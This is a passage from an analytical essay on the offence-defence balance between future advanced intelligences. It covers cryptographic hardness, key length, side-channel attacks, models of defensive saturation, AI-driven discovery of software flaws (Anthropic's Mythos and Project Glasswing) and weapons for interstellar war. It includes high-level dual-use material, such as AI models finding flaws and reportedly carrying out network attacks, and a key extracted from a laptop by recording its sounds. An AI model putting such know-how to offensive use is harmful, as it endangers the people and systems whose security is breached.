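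P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as examples of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

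Suppose we have 100 large whole numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to a given total. Checking a proposed selection takes one sum. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Programmers know faster methods, but none that stays fast as the list grows.

If P equals NP, every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and most encryption fails. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. Individual problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. According to MIT Technology Review, testing whether a number is prime had been known to be in NP since the mid-1970s, and in 2002 three researchers in Kanpur showed that it is also in P.

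Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for Omohundro's argument. It would guarantee only that every fast method fails on some cases, whereas a cipher has to resist attack with practically every key its owner might choose. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is as hard as any problem in NP. But their keys produced only special cases of it, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to solve those.

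Encryption needs a one-way function, which is quick to compute but which no fast method can reverse for a random input, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. In 2020 a team used about 2,700 years of processor time to find the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, though a laptop can multiply those factors in well under a thousandth of a second. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that they exist.

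Russell Impagliazzo set out the possibilities in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) as five worlds, any of which might be ours. He explained them with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. The teacher is in much the same position as Omohundro's weak party.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
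|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly enough | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the teacher can check |
| Heuristica | Hard cases exist but are hard to find | Spend about as long finding a problem as Gauss needs to solve it |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to produce, but not together with their answers | Set a problem that neither of them can solve |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Set a problem that defeats Gauss and then show him the answer |
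| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also share the answer with the rest of the class while Gauss listens |

P ≠ NP rules out little more than Algorithmica. An incumbent that wants to protect its records needs at least Minicrypt, where one-way functions make ordinary ciphers and digital signatures possible. It doesn't need the public-key encryption available in Cryptomania, which is for parties that have never shared a secret, because it can give its own machines their keys when it builds them.

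The one-time pad stays secure even in Algorithmica. The two ends share a random key as long as the message, use it once and then destroy it. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that nobody can break this encryption. An incumbent could send a colony off with enough pads for centuries of messages. A pad does little to protect stored records, though, because the owner then has to guard a key as big as the records.

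A recent claim shows how little such results can mean for a particular encryption scheme. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that a group including Impagliazzo would review the proof, which no outsider had yet validated. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, left the proof's correctness aside and calculated how large a problem must be before the new method saves any work. Even the better version of the method just tries every possibility until the problem reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with nearly 40,000 digits and more than any computer could hold.

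The following month Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum for the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it, and this minimum eventually outgrows every fixed power of the grid's width. But if the formula's unstated constant is 1, the minimum for a grid 1,000 numbers wide is only about 500,000 operations, fewer than the million numbers in the grid. NDTV reported in *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* that the proof had passed automated checks but that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it.

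How fast a problem's difficulty grows with its size doesn't determine how hard it is at the size of a real key. The problem may be infeasible at every practical size even if its difficulty grows slowly, or easy at the size of a real key despite a proof that it eventually becomes hard. An incumbent needs to know how hard its cipher is to break at the key size it uses, and no one can prove that with present mathematics.

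### How long a key has to be

Suppose an incumbent has a sound cipher, meaning that an attacker can do no better than try every key. Each bit added to the key then doubles the attacker's search and adds very little to the owner's work. The standard cipher AES scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 with a 256-bit key. Using the longer key takes the owner 40% more work and makes the search 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) times as long.

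A conventional computer that tries encryption keys one by one must erase at least one bit per key. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules (Landauer's limit). Trying all 128-bit keys would take at least about 10¹⁶ joules, which a large power station generates in four months. For 256-bit keys, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, the mass-energy of some 20 million suns.

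A civilisation that could convert whole stars into energy might find that much energy in one galaxy, but the incumbent can respond by using a longer key. With about 57 more bits, the search would need more than the mass-energy of the observable universe, including dark matter and dark energy. Adding 70 instead would raise the requirement to more than ten thousand times that mass-energy.

In encryption, k has no fixed value, because the defender can raise it with very little extra computation. If a rival becomes a million times stronger, adding 20 bits to the key offsets the increase. The same rival would easily capture a moon where k is 3.

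The energy figures depend on how the attacker searches. An attacker could wait for the universe to cool, since erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković estimated in 2017 that waiting could multiply the computation possible from a given store of energy by 10³⁰. Adding about 100 bits to the key would offset that. Reversible computing could save the attacker even more energy, because it largely avoids Landauer's minimum.

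Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search algorithm finds a key among 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2^(n/2) steps, so finding a 256-bit key takes about as many steps as finding a 128-bit key by ordinary search. Other researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better without exploiting the cipher's internal structure. Doubling the length of the key restores the original protection. Splitting the search among a million machines makes it only about a thousand times faster.

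The number of computing steps is also limited, even for a computer that erases nothing. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2002 that everything in the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang, or roughly 2³⁹⁹. An ordinary search for a 400-bit key would need more than that, and so would a quantum search for an 800-bit key, which fits in 100 bytes.

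A mathematical shortcut threatens encryption much more than faster hardware does. Peter Shor found one in 1994 that lets a large quantum computer factor numbers quickly, so lengthening a key based on factoring gives little protection against it. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #197* that three US agencies had issued a joint statement on recent cryptographic advances. Eight technology companies and the US government were urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which uses problems that Shor's method doesn't solve. He was still waiting for more clarity.

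An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once someone finds a faster way to break the cipher. An incumbent that wants to keep a secret for a thousand years therefore needs a cipher that nobody breaks in that time. At the ceiling, it might know which of Impagliazzo's worlds it lives in, and so which kinds of cryptography are possible. Until then, it is trusting its cipher because no one is known to have found a better attack.

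### What a lock protects

Encryption can protect the incumbent's plans, the positions of its machines and its control over them. If its factories obey only commands that carry its digital signature, a latecomer that captures one can't order it to do anything. If a latecomer tries to seize the incumbent's encrypted records, the incumbent can make a planet's worth of them unreadable by erasing every copy of a 256-bit key, which takes almost no energy.

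But a latecomer may not want the records. At technological maturity it already has every useful design, so the incumbent's most valuable possessions are probably its matter and energy. The latecomer could melt down a factory whose software it can't read and use the material to build its own. If factories can copy themselves in an hour, as Omohundro said of Drexler's design, encryption would delay the latecomer very little. An enemy that only wants to destroy the factory doesn't need to read its software either.

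Omohundro saw that the argument needed a physical counterpart to encryption, and he proposed scrambling an energy supply. He reasoned that energy can do work only for someone who knows where it is and what form it is in. The owner therefore mixes it up pseudorandomly, so that it looks like disorder to an attacker, and keeps the key that reverses the mixing. Omohundro presented the idea in slides in 2010 without describing a device or estimating the losses. In a 2012 abstract on the Self-Aware Systems site, he called "physical analogs of cryptographic techniques" important to the balance of power, again without describing one.

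Such a lock looks physically impractical for large stores of energy. Suppose the incumbent charges a million cells, each in one of two directions set by the key. An attacker can measure each cell's direction. Measuring a cell and later erasing the result need use no more energy than Landauer's minimum, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit at 3 kelvin, and any ordinary cell holds far more than that. To make measuring not worthwhile, the owner must hide no more than this minimum in each scrambled bit, so hiding a single joule takes at least 3.5 × 10²² scrambled bits. The owner must also keep outside disturbances from altering those bits, or the key will no longer reverse the scrambling.

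Making an energy store look like ordinary heat doesn't protect it unless the store is also very cold. An ideal heat engine running between a 300-kelvin store and empty space could turn about 95% of the heat into work without any key. Nuclear fuel is even harder to protect by scrambling, because its energy is in the nuclei, and an attacker can fuse hydrogen however its atoms are arranged. For bulk matter and energy, encryption therefore gives no reason to think k is above 1. It may still help the defender fight by keeping its positions and orders secret.

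### Ways round sound mathematics

Even where encryption protects the right thing, attackers seldom have to search for the key. In 1942 the Soviet office that printed one-time pads issued some pages twice. The cipher was unbreakable only if each page was used once, and the duplicates eventually allowed American codebreakers to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

A software flaw can make a long key easy to guess without its owner noticing. Between 2006 and 2008, a mistaken edit to the Debian version of the Linux operating system left its random number generator with only 32,768 possible starting points. Users thought their keys were too long to search, but an attacker could try every key of a given type and length in a short time, as if the keys had only 15 bits.

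Computers also leak information while they work. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer showed that a microphone near a laptop could pick up the faint sounds of its electronics as it decrypted messages they had chosen. They used those sounds to extract a 4,096-bit key within an hour. An attacker may not need a microphone if it can deceive an insider. In 2011 an employee of the security company RSA opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email about recruitment, and the intruders who sent it went on to steal data about the login devices that RSA sold.

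A self-improving intelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes like reusing one-time pads or opening malicious spreadsheets. Omohundro wanted such systems to prove mathematically that their software and hardware are secure, but in the 2012 abstract on the Self-Aware Systems site he warned that these proofs "are only as good as the models" behind them. A proof that the laptop's program never reveals its key would not have stopped the microphone from picking it up if the model of the laptop left out the sound it made.

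## How the balance shifts as both sides become more capable

An attacker who finds a flaw in the software that runs encryption may never need to break the encryption itself. The software's owner searches for the same flaws to repair them. As intelligences improve, both sides get better at this search and can build more weapons and better sensors. If they improve equally, the ratio between their strengths stays the same, but one side could still gain an advantage.

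That would be true if k were a fixed number, and some political scientists have written as if it were. Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that at a balance of 3 to 1, a state must invest $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences. This implies that $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, questioned whether the ratio stays the same as investment grows. They modelled a ground invasion and a search for software flaws, with both sides investing equally. In both models, the first increases in investment helped the attacker and later ones helped the defender.

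### Ten mountain passes

Imagine a border with ten mountain passes, each with room for 1,000 soldiers from either side. An attacker needs two soldiers to overcome each defender. The defender doesn't know which passes the attacker will choose, so it divides its army evenly among all ten. The attacker fills as many passes as it can and leaves the others alone. With these numbers, Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives the following results for two equal armies.

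| Soldiers on each side | Defenders in each pass | Passes attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

In every row, a defender in a pass is worth two attackers. While the armies are small, the attacker overcomes this advantage by concentrating its soldiers where the defence is thin. But no more than 1,000 attackers fit into a pass, so once the defender can put 500 soldiers in each pass, the attacker can't break through anywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this point defensive saturation.

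The model leaves out reinforcements and treats all the passes as alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that more realistic versions give the same pattern. An incumbent with sensors all round its moon would do better than the table shows, because it could see where the attack was going and move its forces there.

The First World War offers a rough check, since the armies on its two main European fronts had similar weapons. In the west, trenches ran without a break for about 700 kilometres from the North Sea to Switzerland, and for more than three years the line seldom moved far. The eastern front was much longer and had fewer soldiers per kilometre. There, an offensive that began at Gorlice in May 1915 drove the Russians back hundreds of kilometres by the autumn. The Russians were also short of shells, so the thinner spread of soldiers explains only part of their retreat.

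Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Allied landing in Normandy in June 1944. The Allies used deception to keep German forces spread along the coast and then heavily outnumbered them at the landing sites, but Sword Beach still became congested. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every likely beach, while the Allies would have had little room to land more troops at once.

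### One hundred software flaws

The software model concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's maintainers don't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability q, independently of the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker if the attacker has found it (probability q) and the defender has missed it (probability 1 − q). The attacker can therefore expect to have 100q(1 − q) useful flaws.

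| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance that the attacker has at least one | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 1.01 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% | no attacking effort is enough |

If each unit of effort finds one flaw, k is the effort with which an attacker can expect to find one useful flaw, divided by the defender's effort. It stays far below 1 until the defender has found nearly every flaw, then rises very steeply.

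If an attacker needs only one flaw to get in, a defender that finds 99% of the flaws will probably still fail. Larger systems need an even more thorough search. If a program has a million flaws and each side finds 99% of them, the defender misses 10,000, and the attacker finds about 9,900 of those.

These numbers would change in real searches, because searchers who use similar tools tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps the defender, who can repair any flaw that both sides find. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the flaws found by automated tools might overlap more than those found by human searchers.

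The two sides may also differ in skill, and a lead in skill, like other leads, helps with attack as well as defence. Suppose that an incumbent can find 90% of the flaws in any system and a latecomer can find 50%, and that each runs software with 100 flaws. The latecomer will know of about 5 flaws in the incumbent's software that the incumbent has missed, while the incumbent will know of about 45 in the latecomer's software that the latecomer has missed.

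### What the late gain for defence requires

The defender catches up in this model only under conditions that the formula takes for granted:

- **A finite stock of flaws.** The defender must be able to find almost all of them.
- **Prompt repair.** The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it, but the flaw remains usable until the defender has installed a repair.
- **Few new flaws.** If changes to a program add 10 flaws a month and each repair takes three months, about 30 flaws are open at any time, however good the search.
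- **Comparable effort.** A defender that doesn't search gains nothing from better tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a study of organisations that are slow to update their security, stresses that the late gain depends on companies actually investing in defence.

Some kinds of attack never reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a ship firing interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. If two hits sink the ship, equal growth on both sides has helped the attacker. To prevent this, the defender would have to surround the ship with interceptors so densely that no missile could get past, but the interceptors would get in one another's way long before they were that dense. Defensive drones might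 do better, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe considered that far from certain.

Attackers can still have the advantage after both sides improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that near a performance ceiling, the defender may have little or no technical lead to offset that advantage.

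### AI and software flaws in 2025 and 2026

Software is the only area where both sides have recently improved fast enough to test part of the model. Before that, defenders seem to have been near the top row of the table. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 privately held zero-days and estimated that only about 6% became publicly known in a year. If defenders were finding so few of the flaws attackers had, better tools for everyone would at first have helped attackers.

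AI systems have since shown that they can repair flaws as well as find them. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched widely used open-source programs containing planted flaws. Working on programs that nobody was attacking at the time, the finalists' systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, taking about 45 minutes on average to submit a repair.

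The Firefox browser shows what a well-staffed defender can do. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a single release in April 2026 fixed 271 flaws found by a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

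Mozilla's post says that "The defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. The company had seen no kind of flaw that skilled people could find but the model couldn't, and no flaw that the best human researchers couldn't have found. But a finite number may still be very large. The first search found 22 flaws and the stronger model then found about twelve times as many, so a third search might find few or many.

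A better test would compare two independent searches of the same program. If each found 100 flaws and 80 were the same, the program would probably contain about 125, and each search would have found most of them. If only 10 were the same, it would probably contain about 1,000. Mozilla's post doesn't report this overlap, so it doesn't show how close the searches are to finding all of Firefox's flaws.

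Repair has been much slower across open-source software as a whole, much of which volunteers maintain. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to search for flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs itself and publishes the results. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

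| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Between those dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of repaired flaws by about 3. Anthropic's models had also produced 37,966 candidates by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94% of those real. The 94% includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

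Outsiders have disputed what the counts mean. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that he could not make sense of the data while Anthropic withheld the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 repairs, 15 of them added since September. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the lower count to a status label in Anthropic's public record. The total of 629 includes every repair that maintainers have released. In September, VulnCheck had quoted a total of 421 from the same dashboard, which implies about 200 more repairs by November. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

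The criticism about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no security flaw. He confirmed six as low-severity flaws. Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search and verifies every finding first, says maintainers have repaired 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That figure is self-reported and covers only 15 projects, and the flaws may have been easier to fix.

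A released repair doesn't protect users until they install it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the security company Tuskira's study of the early Glasswing reports. Maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, but Tuskira estimated that a business would have a repair in place three to five months after the private report. In that time, the maintainer has to write the repair, others have to add it to their databases and products, and the business has to test that it doesn't break anything. One flaw in the image-processing program ImageMagick can affect eighteen or more packages that include its code.

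Almost all of this delay depends on human labour and institutions. Anthropic wrote in May that people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws had become the bottleneck because finding them had become much easier. A self-improving intelligence that maintained its own software would not have to wait for a volunteer or a quarterly update. The 45-minute repairs in DARPA's contest are probably a better guide to how quickly it could make repairs than Tuskira's figure of months, though the contest repairs didn't have to pass through thousands of businesses.

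None of these projects tested a defender against an opponent that was attacking at the same time. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had confirmed that Mythos could also carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself. That result doesn't show how well such attacks would work against a defender using the same model. In a 2016 DARPA contest, seven automated systems did attack one another while repairing their own software, but they worked on small programs written for the contest.

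Present results support the first part of the model better than the second. Better search is exposing flaws faster than most defenders can repair them, and anyone else with a similar AI model could find the same flaws before they are fixed. But the results can't show how many flaws will remain when search tools stop improving, or how quickly a mature intelligence would create new ones. Mozilla warns in a footnote that software may become too complicated for people to understand as AI does more of the programming. Its bugs could then grow more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve, or perhaps faster. An intelligence that rewrites itself every day might create many new flaws, but it should create fewer as it nears the technological ceiling and has less reason to change its software.

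### Castles, cannon, trenches and tanks

The advantage has shifted between attackers and defenders several times in the history of war, as each side responded to the other's inventions. For much of the Middle Ages, a small garrison in a stone castle could hold out for months against a far larger army. Cannon made high stone walls much less useful. The land walls of Constantinople had resisted sieges for about a thousand years, but in 1453 an Ottoman army with heavy guns took the city in less than two months. That army also greatly outnumbered the defenders.

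Italian engineers then designed low, thick walls backed with earth, with angled bastions that let defenders fire along every stretch of wall. Besiegers could still take such fortresses, but often very slowly. The Spanish siege of Ostend lasted from 1601 to 1604. In the First World War, trenches, barbed wire and machine guns gave defenders on the western front a large advantage, but in 1940 German armoured divisions, with air support, helped to defeat France in six weeks.

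Scholars disagree a good deal about this sequence. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy compared earlier writers' judgements of which side had the advantage in each period of European history. The writers agreed about some periods, such as a defensive advantage from about 1200 to 1450 and an offensive one from then until about 1525, but they were divided about the following century or so. They also meant different things by the balance, including how easy it was to conquer territory and how mobile armies were in battle. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theories of war.

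Levy's findings make it hard to say exactly when the balance shifted, but they don't suggest that it never did. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill hopes that a mature defensive advantage might last. This depends on nobody then being able to invent a new weapon that shifts the balance back towards offence, as the cannon and the tank did.

This reasoning assumes that invention ended the earlier periods. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that technology can shift the balance by creating a new kind of conflict, changing how effective given forces are, or changing how much force each side can field. Maturity would stop the first two, but a mature intelligence and its rivals could still gain matter and energy, and so field more force. The trenches of the Western Front required large armies as well as new weapons, because neither side could have manned so long a line without millions of soldiers.

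A mature power could even lose a defensive advantage by expanding. The defender with 5,000 soldiers in ten passes lets nobody through. If it gains territory with another ten passes but no more soldiers, it can put only 250 in each, and an attacker with equal forces will break through with 2,500. In a contest such as missiles against interceptors, growth on both sides would favour the attacker even if nobody gained territory. MacAskill's argument therefore works best for something like a star system that has its own saturated defences and doesn't depend on forces stationed elsewhere.

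### Developing defences first

People may be able to influence the balance if it depends partly on which technologies they develop and in what order. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten, such as better air filtration, vaccines and secure software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a similar case that people should try to shift the balance in cyber conflict towards defence, whichever side it favours now.

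One way to help defenders is to give them a new tool before others can get it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations for this reason. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access for security teams and a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler made the more ambitious proposal that states agree to deploy defences on a huge scale while limiting weapons of attack. He expects advanced AI to make this possible by letting states design and build complex systems very quickly, including defensive equipment and ways to check what their rivals are building. He considers the term "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it rests on the tacit assumption that the two sides deploy attack and defence on roughly equal scales.

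Suppose two rivals each have 100 units that can attack or defend, and let k be the number of attacking units that one defending unit can stop. If k is 1, each rival must keep all 100 units on guard to be secure. Now suppose both agree to build 90 units that can only defend and 10 that can attack. Neither can send more than 10 units against the other's 90, so both are safe at home as long as k is above 1/9. Such an agreement can therefore make defence secure even where attacking is somewhat easier, unit for unit. But it fails if one side can secretly build more attacking units or convert its defensive ones, so it depends heavily on verification.

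If offence starts with a very large advantage, reducing it only somewhat could also leave both sides worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a large advantage, because they could keep the peace with few arms. They did worst when offence had an intermediate advantage, because deterring an attack then took many arms. A very large offensive advantage made war likely, but the wars tended to be short and less costly.

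Choosing the right technologies also requires some idea of what they will do. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security experts about the effects of AI. None of the experts was confident that they could predict those effects.

The main objection is that work on defence can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software flaws, which an attacker can use to find a way in. The objection applies less to an air filter, to a longer encryption key, which helps only the key's owner, or to software that its designers have proved free of a whole class of flaws.

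The flaw-discovery model shows how much a defender might gain by getting a new tool before the attacker does. If each side finds 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker has about 9 that the defender has missed. If only the defender has a tool that finds 50%, that number falls to 5. Once the attacker gets the same tool, it rises to 25, even if the defender has already repaired everything it found. To end up with fewer than the original 9, the defender needs a tool that finds more than 90% of the flaws and time to repair them before the attacker gets it.

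## How distance affects attack and defence in space

The soldiers in the mountain-pass model start at the border, but an attacker from another star has to cross a great distance first. In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered an extreme case, a war between a civilisation that holds the Milky Way and one that holds Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. Each can use most of its galaxy's energy, and they have roughly equal numbers of stars and amounts of matter. Neither has anything important left to invent. Millidge assumed that nothing travels faster than light and that wormholes and unlimited energy sources don't exist. The essay covers only physical weapons and two sides, leaving out alliances, espionage and attacks on software.

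Millidge isn't a physicist, and he warned that he could easily be wrong about details. He concluded that an attacker would need far more matter and energy to destroy a prepared defender than the defender would need to survive, which would put k far above 1. From this he inferred that war would be irrational and that whoever settled a galaxy first would keep it. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented the analysis to a wider audience in 2026. Some of Millidge's figures are wrong, but most of the mistakes don't change the conclusion.

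### Beams

The first weapon is a laser powered by starlight. Each star would have a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures most of its light, and lasers at many stars would fire at the same spot. Millidge estimated their combined power at 10³⁵ watts, about 1% of what the stars of the Milky Way give out. Blowing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would need about two milliseconds. Millidge gave ten microseconds and Wiblin "a few microseconds", but all three times are too short for anyone on the planet to respond.

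Focusing the beam is harder than Millidge suggested. Light spreads as it travels, but it spreads less if it comes from a wider array of lasers. The radius of the spot is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the array. At a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, hitting a spot 300 km in radius from 2.5 million light years away requires an array nearly 100 million km wide, about two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge thought thousands of kilometres would be enough. But the same rule applies to telescopes, and he wrote that one able to see a one-kilometre detail in Andromeda would have to be 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

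An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies this mistake but overcorrects it. It calls for an array at least 100 billion km wide, which would focus the light on a spot less than 300 metres in radius. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) applies the rule to an array one kilometre wide, calculates that the beam would be about three light years wide on arrival, and concludes that beams don't work between galaxies. But a galaxy-scale civilisation could build a much larger array, since one 100 million km wide would fit inside the Dyson sphere of a single star. Even with planet-sized arrays, the spot would be about 3 million km in radius, and a beam of 10³⁵ watts would break apart a planet like Earth inside it in under ten minutes.

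The anonymous critique also objects that lasers in different star systems can't coordinate during a battle, because signals between them take years. The delay would stop them from quickly choosing new targets together, but they could still carry out an attack planned far enough ahead.

No signal travels faster than light, so a target gets no warning before a beam hits it. This seems to give attackers a large advantage, but distance also makes their information old. An attacker in Andromeda firing at the Milky Way has to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, which gives the target five million years to move.

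A habitat with an engine can use that time to move unpredictably, whereas stars and planets follow predictable paths. Suppose the habitat changes its velocity by up to 1 km/s, in a direction the attacker can't predict, just after the light the attacker is using has left it. When the beam arrives, the habitat could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is 1 km/s multiplied by the time it has had to move. Dividing the circle's area by that of a beam spot 300 km in radius gives the number of places where the attacker might have to aim.

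| Distance to the attacker | Time to move | Radius of the circle | Beam spots needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 17 light years | about 3 × 10²³ |
| 4.2 light years | 8.4 years | 265 million km | about 8 × 10¹¹ |
| Ten light minutes | 20 minutes | 1,200 km | 16 |
| One light second | 2 seconds | 2 km | 1 |

An attacker in Andromeda has practically no chance of hitting the habitat by luck, and the chance is still tiny from the nearest star. From ten light minutes away, sixteen shots are enough to hit it, and from one light second the habitat can't get out of the beam.

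Empty space serves the same purpose as the million vaults around the command centre, and the defender doesn't have to build it. The anonymous critique points out that dispersed habitats give off as much heat as concentrated ones, so an enemy can still detect them. But the habitats don't have to be invisible, because their heat shows only where they were when they emitted it.

An attacker could try to sweep a whole galaxy instead of aiming at particular habitats. Boiling away a layer of steel one metre thick takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ joules per square metre. An attacker would need more than 100 million years to deliver that much energy once to every part of a disc 100,000 light years across, even if it used all the starlight of its own galaxy. The defender could build new habitats much faster than the attacker destroyed them.

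Millidge also suggested sheltering important machines behind a black hole, which would swallow part of the beam and bend the rest around them. This looks unsafe because, according to the critique, a black hole's gravity can focus light behind it, so some of the shelter might be brighter than open space.

### Relativistic projectiles

A relativistic projectile is an object sent at a large fraction of the speed of light to destroy its target by impact. Unlike a beam, it can carry sensors and a small engine. Millidge expected it to survey the enemy galaxy during the last ten thousand to a hundred thousand years of its flight, choose a target and steer into it. A habitat could not evade such a projectile by changing course once in five million years.

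A projectile travels more slowly than light, so light from its launch arrives first. Over a distance d, light takes d/c and the projectile takes d/v, where c is the speed of light and v is the projectile's speed. A defender that sees the launch therefore has a warning time of d(1/v − 1/c).

| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Warning from 2.5 million light years | Warning from 4.2 light years | Warning from ten light minutes |
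|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules | 278,000 years | 170 days | 67 seconds |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 25,000 years | 15 days | 6 seconds |
| 0.999999c | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ joules | 2.5 years | 2 minutes | less than a thousandth of a second |

An attacker can shorten the defender's warning by sending the projectile faster, but the fastest projectile in the table needs more than 500 times as much energy per kilogram as the slowest. Over shorter distances, the attacker has less reason to use that much energy, because even a projectile travelling at 0.9c gives the defender little warning.

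The attacker might also hide the launch among its other industrial activity, so that the defender has no warning until a sensor detects the projectile in flight. If a defender near the Sun detects a projectile moving at 0.9c by light that left it at Pluto's distance, about 5.5 light hours away, the projectile arrives 37 minutes later. Millidge expected a prepared defender to do much better by placing sensors far outside its galaxy and thin clouds of dust along the likely approaches. A projectile flying through the dust would light up and might be damaged.

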